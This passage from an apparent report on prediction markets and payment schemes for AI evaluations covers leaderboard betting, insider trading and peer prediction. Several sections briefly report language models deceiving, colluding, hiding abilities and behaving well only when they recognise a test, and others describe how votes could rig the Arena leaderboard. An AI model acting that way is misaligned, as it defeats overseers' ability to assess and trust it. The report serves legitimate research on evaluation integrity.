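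Some earlier studies might also have missed a lasting effect. Prices move for other reasons too, and 15 bets are far too few to detect a difference of a few points after several weeks. Camerer's experiment could not have shown an effect after 60 days because the races ended within the hour.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studies much wealthier manipulators. It mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. In the paper's computer simulation of an election market, one trader has far more money than the others and misjudges the candidates' chances. In each round, the other traders receive a noisy but informative signal about public opinion, update their beliefs and bet.

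The rich trader moves the price in proportion to his share of all the money in the market and to the size of his error. The price then recovers, but more slowly if other traders copy the market or are reluctant to change their minds. In the simulation, a trader's new belief is *s* times the old one plus (1 − *s*) times the latest signal. After three rounds, about 3% of an old mistake remains if *s* is 0.3, the average in the standard version, compared with 73% if *s* is 0.9.

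Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much one person can bet. Such limits would help only if the platform could stop people from opening several accounts.

The simulated market recovers because every trader keeps receiving new information about the truth for free. That assumption is reasonable for an election, with its daily polls and news, but poor for a market on an AI evaluation that nobody has repeated.

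### A market on one obscure evaluation

Suppose a small evaluator publishes a safety score for a new model, and a market asks whether an independent re-run will come within 3 points of that score. A dozen people trade, *b* is $100, and no other site has a forecast. Informed traders put the chance at 20%. The developer would like customers to see 80%, and can move the price there at an expected loss of $83.

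This market has all the features that slowed correction on Manifold, and it also has an interested party with money. Replication markets did well with few trades, but a psychologist has much less to gain from a high price on her own paper than a developer has from a high price on its safety score. The developer might also already know the answer or be able to influence the re-run.

The other traders can't tell whether good news or the developer's money raised the price. To find out, one of them would have to repeat the evaluation for $20,000 and then bet on the result. If there is a 20% chance that the score holds up, her bet would earn at most $133 on average. For the bet to cover the cost of the re-run, *b* would have to be about $15,000, and the sponsor could then lose up to $10,400 on each claim. The sponsor could re-run about half of the claims for the same money. If the organiser settled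 only 5% of the claims and refunded the rest, *b* would have to be 20 times larger still.

The market could weaken a bond if its prices decided which evaluations to re-run. Suppose a scheme re-runs 20% of the claims priced below 50% and only 2% of the others, and a re-run always exposes a false score. If an evaluator could gain $1 million by lying, a bond of slightly more than $4 million would deter it while the price stayed at 20%. If the developer pushed the price to 80%, the bond would have to exceed $49 million. A scheme can avoid this by re-running a fixed share of all claims, whatever their price, and using low prices only to choose additional ones. A competitor could still pay to have a good evaluation re-run, but that would do less harm.

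Other precautions take little effort. A site could report the average price over the whole trading period, so that moving the price on the last day would have little effect on the reported figure. It could also show readers how much money would move the price by 5 points. A reader who learned that $11 was enough would probably give the forecast less weight.

The organiser could also publish an independent survey of experts next to the price. On Manifold, markets with an outside estimate seemed to recover about twice as fast. In Gordon's pooled data, the unpaid surveys were nearly as accurate as the markets. Survey respondents also get only one answer each, however rich they are. When an evaluation is obscure and an interested party is wealthy, the survey may well be the better forecast, if the organiser chooses the respondents and excludes anyone who works for the developer.

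## What happens when people bet on AI leaderboards?

People already bet real money on public leaderboards that evaluate AI models. The most popular one for betting is Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. Every month, Polymarket traders bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking, and Kalshi traders bet on which model will lead it.

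Figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million in trading on Polymarket's monthly contracts from August 2025 to October 2026, and about $12 million on Kalshi's. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026, when Kalshi's was less than $100,000. Combined volume in the November markets had reached about $1.95 million by the 24th.

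As in the Iran market, trading volume overstates the money at risk. DeFi Rate also counts every Kalshi contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists a December 2025 purchase of 16,000 contracts for $16. The contracts were on "Company B", a placeholder that Polymarket could later replace with a real company's name. That trade would add $16,000 to the total if counted at face value.

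### What the contracts pay on

For December 2026, both platforms use Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December, but DeFi Rate lists several differences in their rules.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | a company | a single model |
| Time of the check (US Eastern) | noon | 10 a.m. |
| Measure | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| First tie-break | Arena Score, including decimals not shown | Arena Score |
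| Further tie-breaks | alphabetical order of the companies | more votes, then earlier release |

Polymarket excludes models that carry Arena's AutoEval label. If the leaderboard is offline at noon, Polymarket waits for it to return. If it never returns, the market pays holders of the "Other" contract.

Arena's Rank (UB) places one model behind another only if the gap between their scores exceeds the margin of error, so several models can tie for first. Kalshi then pays out on the one with the highest score, even if the difference could easily be due to chance.

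A change in Polymarket's rules could decide who is paid. In December 2025, a tie on the Arena score went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. The rules quoted by Struct used Google and xAI as the example and didn't mention hidden decimals. Suppose xAI's best model had 1,500.4 points and Google's had 1,499.6, and Arena displayed both as 1,500. If Polymarket had gone by the displayed score, Google's backers would have received $1 per contract and xAI's nothing, although xAI was ahead. Under the December 2026 rules, xAI's backers would be paid for the same scores.

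Both platforms also use the leaderboard without "style control", a statistical adjustment for voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers. A model can therefore gain points through presentation, so a bet on the company that leads the adjusted ranking could still lose.

The two platforms often pay out differently. Every model that Kalshi had listed lost in July, September and October 2026, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic in the first two of those months and on Google in October. Kalshi had listed only three models for October, none of which finished first. A trader who correctly expected a Google model to lead that month would have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi.

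### A forecast of a ranking

On 24 November, Polymarket's price implied a 97.25% chance that Google would lead the leaderboard at the end of the month. The forecast covered only that ranking on that date, so it did not mean that Google's models were almost certainly the best for programming, research or anything else a customer might need.

A large difference in payout can reflect a tiny difference in voters' opinions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points that day and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528. Arena's scores use the same scale as chess ratings, on which an 11-point lead means that voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 51.6% of the time. If both models kept those scores until settlement, a Kalshi contract on Carbon would pay $1 and one on Argon would pay nothing. Payouts on Polymarket wouldn't depend on which of the two won.

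Kalshi also has a contract on LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly rewrite questions so that models can't just memorise the answers. The contract pays on which company leads the benchmark's Coding Average, which combines code generation and code completion, at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Kalshi ignores any later revision of the table, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). If the organisers corrected an error on 1 January and a different company moved into first place, the traders who had bet on the original leader would still keep the money.

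In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some experts thought Fable 5's score already reflected its new safety filters, which also affect some harmless coding requests. The score may therefore measure the model with its filters rather than the model's own ability, much as an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness.

Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for a contract on Anthropic, but a panel of eight experts gave the company a median chance of only 35%, slightly behind OpenAI at 36.7%. The panel also saw a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company was Abacus.AI, whose Smaug-Agentic model was in fifth place. Seven of the eight panellists thought a new OpenAI Codex model was most likely to change the race, so they were partly forecasting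 when OpenAI would release one.

### How few votes could change the ranking?

A trader who can't predict the leaderboard might try to change it so that his contracts pay out, which he couldn't achieve just by pushing the price in a thin market.

Two studies in early 2025 found that Arena was vulnerable to vote rigging, though neither team attacked the live leaderboard. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred extra votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an attacker would need about a thousand votes if Arena took no countermeasures.

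A newer model's score is easier to manipulate because the model has fewer genuine votes. Suppose a model has won 60% of 5,000 comparisons against opponents of similar strength. About 200 additional wins would raise its score by 11 points, the gap between Carbon and Argon. If the model had 50,000 comparisons, the same increase would take about 2,000 additional wins. A contract could reduce the risk of manipulation by counting only models that had received a minimum number of votes well before settlement.

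Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. Arena already blocked bots, limited how quickly people could vote and looked for suspicious users, and the developers were adding logins and more tests to tell people from machines. These measures make an attack more expensive, but a patient group of real people with ordinary accounts would still be hard to stop.

No proven case of bettors rigging an AI leaderboard is publicly known, but outsiders can't see who cast which votes and would probably not notice a small campaign. Bettors certainly have an incentive to try in some months. On 24 November, a Polymarket contract on Anthropic cost about 1.45 cents, so anyone who could have put Anthropic first would have made roughly 68 times their stake. However, they couldn't have bought many contracts at that price, and the low price suggests traders thought the lead would be hard to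 overturn. Rigging a close race would pay less per contract but take fewer votes.

Developers can also raise their rank without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test several versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the score they liked. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

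Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, as with the evaluator who tried 20 seeds. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest will on average be about 10 points too high. New votes after the release would gradually correct this, but a contract that settled within days could still pay out on the inflated score. Because of private testing, a developer's staff may also know roughly where a model will rank before other traders have heard of it.

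### What happened with five-minute bitcoin bets

Better evidence of possible result-rigging comes from a market unrelated to AI. On Polymarket, people can bet on whether the price of bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a few minutes. By March 2026, people were trading about $30 million to $40 million a day in these contracts. A trader with a large bet could try to win it by buying or selling bitcoin itself just before the contract settled.

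Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University looked for this pattern in trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. When the result of a five-minute period was still uncertain with about ten seconds left (the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents), bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds increased nearly four times as much as when the result was nearly settled.

Prices also tended to move back afterwards. When the result was uncertain, about 25% of the price movement in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten, compared with 8% when it wasn't. These figures exclude moments when a fifteen-minute contract settled at the same time. News should not produce a larger reversal just because a bet is close, so the pattern is hard to explain unless someone was trading to affect the settlement.

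The researchers classed some periods as probably manipulated and found that 821 accounts made $8.2 million during those periods, an average of about $10,000 each. They did not prove that any account holder intended to manipulate the price. Some may have been lucky, or may have noticed the pattern and bet accordingly. In August, Polymarket began using prices averaged over time instead of a single final price, so anyone pushing the price now has to do so for longer to have the same effect.

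Longer contracts seem less vulnerable. Before five-minute contracts existed, last-second trading in fifteen-minute contracts rose by only about 27% more in close contests, and there was no clear additional reversal. The sample had only about 230 close contests, so a small effect may have gone unnoticed. In the researchers' model, a manipulator's expected profit shrinks towards zero as ordinary trading before settlement increases, because a final push becomes less likely to decide the result.

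Arena has the same basic weakness, since people can bet on a number that they also help to set. But a false vote stays in the total until Arena removes it, while the effect of a bitcoin purchase starts to fade within seconds. Averaging the ranking over a week would therefore protect an Arena contract less than averaging the price protects a bitcoin contract. It would still force an attacker to act earlier, which would give Arena more time to find and delete the false votes before anybody is paid.

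### When traders already know the answer

A second risk is that people who work for AI companies could bet using inside information. In December 2025, The Information reported that several Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The timing looks suspicious, but a rumour or a good guess could also explain it.

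In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. By then, more companies were making sure their existing bans on insider stock trading also covered these bets.

The most serious public case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in May 2026 that he had used confidential Google data to place bets on Polymarket, risking $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025. His account, AlphaRaccoon, made a profit of about $1.2 million. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

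These charges concern Google's annual list of popular searches, not AI. The complaint alleges that Spagnuolo looked up the results before Google announced them and bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. Polymarket's traders gave this almost no chance, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026) recounts that Spagnuolo allegedly removed the username AlphaRaccoon from the account after people began speculating online that its owner worked for Google.

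An FBI official called his access to the tool "elevated," but Google said the tool was available to all its employees. If Google is right, thousands of people could have placed the same bets. Polymarket says it flagged him and cooperated with the authorities, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, has also sued him.

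In November 2026, prosecutors reportedly intended to add a charge over bets on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0. They had not yet filed the charge, which would make AI part of the case.

Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first court appearance. On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), citing Wired. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel and Spagnuolo a former Google engineer.

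Both sides can cite earlier cases. In July 2025, a US appeals court vacated the fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who had bought works that he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. The jury instructions had allowed a conviction even if this information had no commercial value to OpenSea. Spagnuolo's prosecutors describe Google's data as commercially valuable, which may help them avoid the same problem.

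In October 2026, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss charges against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of betting on a secret US military operation in Venezuela. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court held that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information. It left for trial the question of whether the contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative covered by that law. The ruling may influence Spagnuolo's case but doesn't bind another trial judge.

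### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

The argument for letting insiders bet is that they make prices more accurate. When the public thought D4vd had almost no chance, someone who knew the result could have corrected the price by betting on him. An employee who knows that a developer's safety claim is false could similarly warn readers by betting against it, without speaking publicly.

An insider reveals more by betting more, but a large bet attracts attention. CBS News reports that Spagnuolo's correct bet on D4vd was only hundreds of dollars. A small market may also offer too little profit for most people to risk their job and a criminal charge. With the automated market maker from the previous section, if *b* is $100 and a false claim is priced at 80%, an employee who is certain the claim will fail can make about $156 by pushing the price down to 5%.

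Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose public information puts the value of a contract at 50 cents, one trade in ten comes from an insider who knows the result, and the other traders buy or sell at random. When somebody wants to buy, there is a 55% chance that the contract will pay, so a seller must ask 55 cents to break even. For the same reason, a buyer can offer no more than 45 cents.

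If insiders make four trades in ten, the prices become 70 and 30 cents. An outsider who estimates a 60% chance from her research would buy at 55 cents but not at 70, so she stops trading and her research no longer affects the price. This may not matter much for release dates, which outsiders mostly have to guess. It matters more for evaluation claims, because those markets are supposed to attract outsiders who examine the evidence.

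Some insiders can also change the result. Spagnuolo allegedly knew which searches were popular, but prosecutors don't claim he altered the list. An engineer who decides when a model is ready could delay its release to win a bet, and a tester could choose settings that make a re-run fail. A tester who spent $2,000 on "No" contracts at 10 cents each would make a profit of $18,000 if the re-run failed, nearly as much as the $20,000 cost of the evaluation.

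A market on AI evaluations should exclude everyone who can influence the settlement, including the developer's release team, the testers and the people who run the leaderboard. Anthropic's ban on equity for its evaluators would not cover such bets. It is harder to decide whether to admit other employees, who may have useful information but no power over the result. Platforms would struggle to enforce any exclusion against someone who used a friend's account.

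## Can payments bring out the truth when nobody can check it?

A leaderboard contract settles on a published number, but some important claims about AI systems have no such number and perhaps never will. Testers can't observe how a model behaves when it is unobserved. A model may hide the ability they are looking for, and there is no answer key for whether advice is good. A payment scheme for such claims can only compare what different evaluators report. UMA's token holders already earn money for agreeing with each other, and they can profit from agreeing on something false. Economists have looked for better ways to compare reports, known as peer prediction, that pay people more for being honest.

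### Why paying for agreement favours "safe"

Suppose two raters read transcripts of a model's work and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". Nine in ten transcripts really are safe. A rater who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, and the two raters' mistakes are independent. The sponsor pays each of them $10 whenever their labels match.

If both raters read carefully and report honestly, they match 68% of the time and each earns an average of $6.80 per transcript. A rater who stops reading and labels everything "safe" matches a careful colleague 74% of the time and earns an average of $7.40. If both raters do this, they always match and each earns $10.

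Even a careful rater who finds a problem has a reason to say "safe", because that answer is more likely to match her colleague's. Careful raters sometimes flag safe transcripts by mistake, so the chance that her colleague will flag the same transcript is only 38%.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) removes this temptation by paying raters for prediction instead of agreement. The system turns each report into a forecast of the other rater's report. Here, "unsafe" implies a 38% chance that the other rater says "unsafe", and "safe" implies a 22% chance. The system scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by stating their real beliefs. A rater who saw a problem believes the chance is 38%, so she expects to earn the most by reporting "unsafe". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying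 as long as the others are honest.

To calculate the 38% and the 22%, the sponsor has to know how common unsafe transcripts are and how often raters err. If the disputed claim is about how often a model misbehaves, the frequency of unsafe transcripts is what the sponsor is trying to find out. "Always say safe" also remains an equilibrium, and it is more profitable for raters than honesty. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, it averages 0.19 when both raters are honest and 0.05 when both say "safe" without reading the transcripts.

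### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a simple way to ensure that raters gain nothing by agreeing without effort. They had in mind websites that pay strangers to label images and online courses where students grade each other. A rater's reward is the rate at which two raters agree on the same item, minus the rate at which the first rater's label on one item matches the second rater's label on a different item.

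Two raters who always say "safe" agree 100% of the time whether they read the same transcript or different ones, so they earn nothing. Careful raters agree 68% of the time on the same transcript. On different transcripts they agree 61.5% of the time, because both say "safe" with probability 0.74² and both say "unsafe" with probability 0.26². The difference of about 6.5 points comes only from reading the same transcript.

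| What the raters do | Average pay for matching | Average pay under the subtraction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful and honest | $6.80 | $0.65 |
| One always says "safe", the other is honest | $7.40 | $0 |
| Both always say "safe" | $10 | $0 |
| Both read carefully and report the opposite | $6.80 | $0.65 |
| One reports the opposite, the other is honest | $3.20 | −$0.65 |

Unlike the earlier scheme, this one doesn't require the sponsor to know the raters' error rates. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The fourth row shows one that pays the same, in which everyone swaps the two labels, but strangers would be unlikely to coordinate on that. If each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who is right more often than not, careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium left, even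 if the system doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

The proof assumes that each rater labels several items that all have the same prior chance of being safe, is right at least half the time when she tries, and can't collude because she doesn't know whose labels the system will compare with hers. It also assumes that only the truth makes careful raters' labels agree, so if a transcript is safe, one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that the other will make the same mistake.

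Rare failures cause a more practical problem. If a share *s* of transcripts is safe and raters are right with probability *p*, an honest rater's average pay is 2(2*p* − 1)²*s*(1 − *s*) times the amount at stake. Suppose reading a transcript costs a rater $5 of her time. To make reading worthwhile, the amount at stake on each transcript must be at least $77 if 90% of transcripts are safe, $701 if 99% are, and almost $7,000 if 99.9% are. Raters could lose that much on a single transcript through bad luck. The sponsor could add a flat payment so that nobody owes money, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, but if 99% of transcripts are safe, it would then pay about $706 for $5 of work. The rule is therefore poorly suited to the rare failures that worry safety testers most.

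### A truth serum for opinions

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. The scoring favours answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

Suppose a large crowd of careful raters reads an unsafe transcript, and about 80% call it unsafe. Those who saw the problem predict that 38% of the crowd will report it, and the others predict 22%, so the average prediction is about 35%. The answer "unsafe" is far more common than predicted, so it scores well. A rater who spots a problem may expect to be in the minority, but Prelec shows that honesty still maximises her expected score.

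The guarantee needs a very large number of raters per item, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider unaffordable for paid labelling. Finding that many raters seems even less realistic for frontier AI models, which only a few organisations can test in depth. A later version of the scheme works with small groups, but it pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

Some evidence suggests that the serum works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items, so they knew that any claim to recognise those was false. The scoring heavily penalised such claims, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. But evaluating an AI model takes work, unlike recognising a brand name. *Self-Resolving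 Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experimental evidence on such methods as limited and mixed, with results that depend on whether participants have to make an effort and whether the scheme also rewards uninformative answers.

### Scoring language models against each other

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate language models. Several models answer the same question at length. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert although it may be tiny, estimates the probability of model B's answer twice, before and after reading model A's answer. A's score is

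ln Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − ln Pr(B's answer).

If reading A's answer triples the expert's estimate, A scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Each model takes both roles with every other model. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused or misleading answer is little help in predicting anything.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The questions have known answers, but the scoring never used those answers, so the researchers could use them afterwards to check whether the scoring had worked. They prompted some models to answer deceptively, and in one test they used a model that had learned, during ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

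The usual alternative is to let one AI model grade another. Such judges did worse than random guessing at separating honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answers it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading ones.

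The scores also worked for training. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

These results are promising for questions with definite answers, but the method did much worse elsewhere. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Judging whether a model's advice is responsible is probably more like answering a humanities question than a mathematical one.

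The choice of expert matters too. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, the best result in that comparison. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a simple right-or-wrong outcome are always low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. They advise users to try several experts on tasks with known answers and keep the best. The method therefore still needs some ground truth, and an expert chosen this way may do badly on questions nobody can check.

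The method is also weak against groups of liars. The paper's theorems cover a model that deceives alone. In one experiment with four models, the scoring penalized deceivers when they were in the minority but rewarded them once they made up half of the group. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored better than deception when two of the four models deceived, but the results were unclear when three did. Qiu and colleagues call collusion an open problem.

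The scores are also only relative, so they can rank two models but can't confirm that either one gets 80% on any test. The deception in these experiments was limited to misleading answers. A model that hides an ability or behaves well only during tests is a different problem, because its answers may all be correct.

### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Prediction markets usually need a result to pay out on. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles on a later forecast instead:

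1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and each report a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier traders gain if they moved the market closer to it and lose if they moved it away.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee, since their own forecasts are too close to the end.

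In one version, a "Yes" contract pays the final probability instead of $1 or nothing. Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 50% to 70% under the logarithmic rule, with *b* set to $100. She gains about $17 if the market closes at 80% and loses about $17 if it closes at 40%.

The last trader knows everything earlier traders revealed and has some information of her own, so her forecast should be the best available stand-in for the truth. An early trader might exaggerate to mislead her, but one false report hardly matters if enough other people with independent information trade in between.

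The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. If each trader has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that a trader can't expect to shift the final forecast by more than 1 percentage point when 21 informed traders follow her. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer might be enough in practice. But a market on an obscure safety evaluation may attract only a dozen traders, most of whom will know very little.

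The proof also assumes that traders are rational, start from the same beliefs and already have their information. It doesn't cover people who must pay to investigate, which could cost $20,000 for an AI evaluation. The design does discourage blind agreement, because traders who repeat the last forecast haven't improved it and earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiment and call empirical tests the most important next step. They also mention that an organiser could place trusted forecasters at the end. This seems the most practical version for AI evaluation, although readers would then have to trust whoever chose the forecasters.

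### Bittensor pays for scores that agree

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people to run AI models and to judge other people's. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), it was the largest decentralised AI project in April 2025, with tokens worth about $2.1 billion. It consists of subnets, each with its own task, such as answering prompts or translating text. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score their work. Validators mostly judge services rather than publish safety claims, but they are paid to evaluate AI outputs, and nobody checks their scores against an answer key.

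Lui and Sun describe how the network combined scores up to February 2025:

1. Each validator gives every miner a score.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support, and cuts any higher score down to it.
3. It adds up the remaining scores, weighted by each validator's stake. Miners share 41% of the newly issued tokens in proportion to these totals.
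4. Validators share another 41%. A validator earns more if it has a larger stake and if it gave high scores early and consistently to miners whom the others also rate highly. Scores above the limit reduce its share.
5. The subnet's creator receives the remaining 18%.

Suppose four validators have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake. The two largest give a miner a score of 0.3. The two smallest test it more thoroughly, find it excellent and give it 0.6 and 0.7. The network cuts both scores to 0.3, so their discovery doesn't raise the miner's total score and may cost them money. If the two smallest had caught the miner cheating and given it 0, its total would have fallen by only 30%.

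#### Copying the other validators

Validators' scores are public so that everyone can verify the payments. As Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains, this lets a validator copy the latest consensus without testing any miners. The copier saves the cost of testing, and the network rewards it for agreeing with the majority. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that newcomers in particular may copy to attract stake. On some subnets, miners ignore requests from validators with little stake. A validator needs good returns to attract stake from other token holders, and copying provides those returns from the start.

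Bittensor responded by hiding the scores temporarily. In a version launched in December 2024, validators on participating subnets submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals and counts only several scoring periods later (Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* describes the mechanism). Copiers see only old scores, so their own scores should match the current ones less closely and they should earn less.

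How well this works must depend on how fast miners change. Old scores are nearly useless to a copier if the best miner is different every week, but a copier loses almost nothing by using them if the ranking barely moves. Even honest validators would be tempted to stop testing on a subnet with reliable miners. Two validators could also share their scores privately before the network reveals them.

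There is little evidence on how well efforts to prevent copying have worked. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying in a Move to Strengthen Validating* reports that TrustedStake, a staking company, said copiers' advantage in returns had become "negligible", partly because of its own system for choosing validators. The company was promoting that system at the time. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, still explains to subnet owners how to prevent copying, which suggests that it remains a concern for the network.

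#### Who has the stake and who gets paid

Lui and Sun, who work at the company FLock.io, analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it. The figures for validators alone are more relevant, because miners don't vote on scores. In the median subnet, the top 1% of validators held 66% of validators' stake and collected 69% of their rewards.

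Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95) and less with their performance (about 0.5). Miners' rewards correlated even less with performance (0.10 to 0.30). Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality.

The concentration figures are solid, but the data don't fully support that conclusion. The rules pay validators in proportion to stake, so a high correlation between stake and pay is partly by design. More importantly, the study measures a validator's "performance" by how closely its scores match the other validators' scores, so a validator who copied everyone else would rate highly. The study did not check whether the best-paid validators had scored the miners correctly.

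To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun suggest capping each wallet's voting stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets. Their other proposals tie rewards more closely to performance, which here would mean paying even more for agreement.

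Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after Lui and Sun's data end. They expected the change to affect concentration, so their figures may not apply in 2026.

### When every evaluator makes the same mistake

The subtraction rule pays careful raters $0.65 per transcript in the earlier example. If both raters instead flag the longest 26% of transcripts, they agree on every transcript they share but on only 61.5% of pairs of different ones. Each then earns about $3.85 per transcript, nearly six times as much. Length may have nothing to do with safety, in which case a careful rater paired with one of these raters would earn nothing on average.

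This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, because in their model the truth is the only thing raters can agree on. Real evaluators can also agree because they run the same public benchmark or use the same AI model as a judge, even if they are neither colluding nor lazy. If five evaluators sincerely rely on one faulty judge, their reports will match on the transcripts it gets wrong, and any scheme that pays for agreement will pay them for the mistake.

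Readers would also become far too confident. Suppose a safety claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each evaluator's verdict is right 80% of the time. If five evaluators make independent mistakes and all approve the model, the probability that it is safe rises to 99.9%. If they all used the same test, the five reports contain no more information than one, and the probability rises only to 80%. A self-resolving market could make the same error, since its traders would treat each new report as fresh evidence and the market would reward them for it based on the final forecast.

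This problem especially affects the claim that a model behaves well when nobody is watching. Apollo's tests suggest that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was taking an alignment test. If a model recognises every evaluator's test and behaves well because of it, the evaluators will all truthfully report good behaviour. An evaluator who disguised her test might get a different result, but peer prediction would at first penalise her for disagreeing with the others.

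Adding a trusted rater helps only if that rater has a better test, since an honest rater using the same faulty test would confirm the mistake. As with the invented brand names, a sponsor could include a few models that it has secretly trained to hide an ability. It would know the right answers for those models and could pay evaluators for finding them, whether or not the evaluators agreed with one another. But evaluators who did well would only have shown that they can find abilities hidden by methods the sponsor knew how to use.

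## What would a staked bounty on an AI evaluation look like?

A staked bounty uses part of an evaluator's bond to reward anyone who shows that her published result is wrong. Researchers have proposed several AI evaluation systems with some of these features, but most are still designs or prototypes.

### Fixing scores in advance

Most of the proposals use commit-reveal. Before evaluators see each other's results, each publishes a hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of her score and a long random number. Later she publishes the score and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, anyone could discover her score before it was revealed by hashing every score from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

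The hash proves that the evaluator chose the score before a certain time, but not that the score is correct. She could also commit to 20 scores and reveal only the one she liked. A scheme therefore has to list every commitment and penalise people who don't reveal theirs.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commit-reveal to language models that grade other models' answers. A judge commits to its score before it learns which model wrote the answer. To show why this matters, Pardasani and Singh had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, first without the models' names and then with them. On political questions, for example, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers 1.56 points higher when it knew the name.

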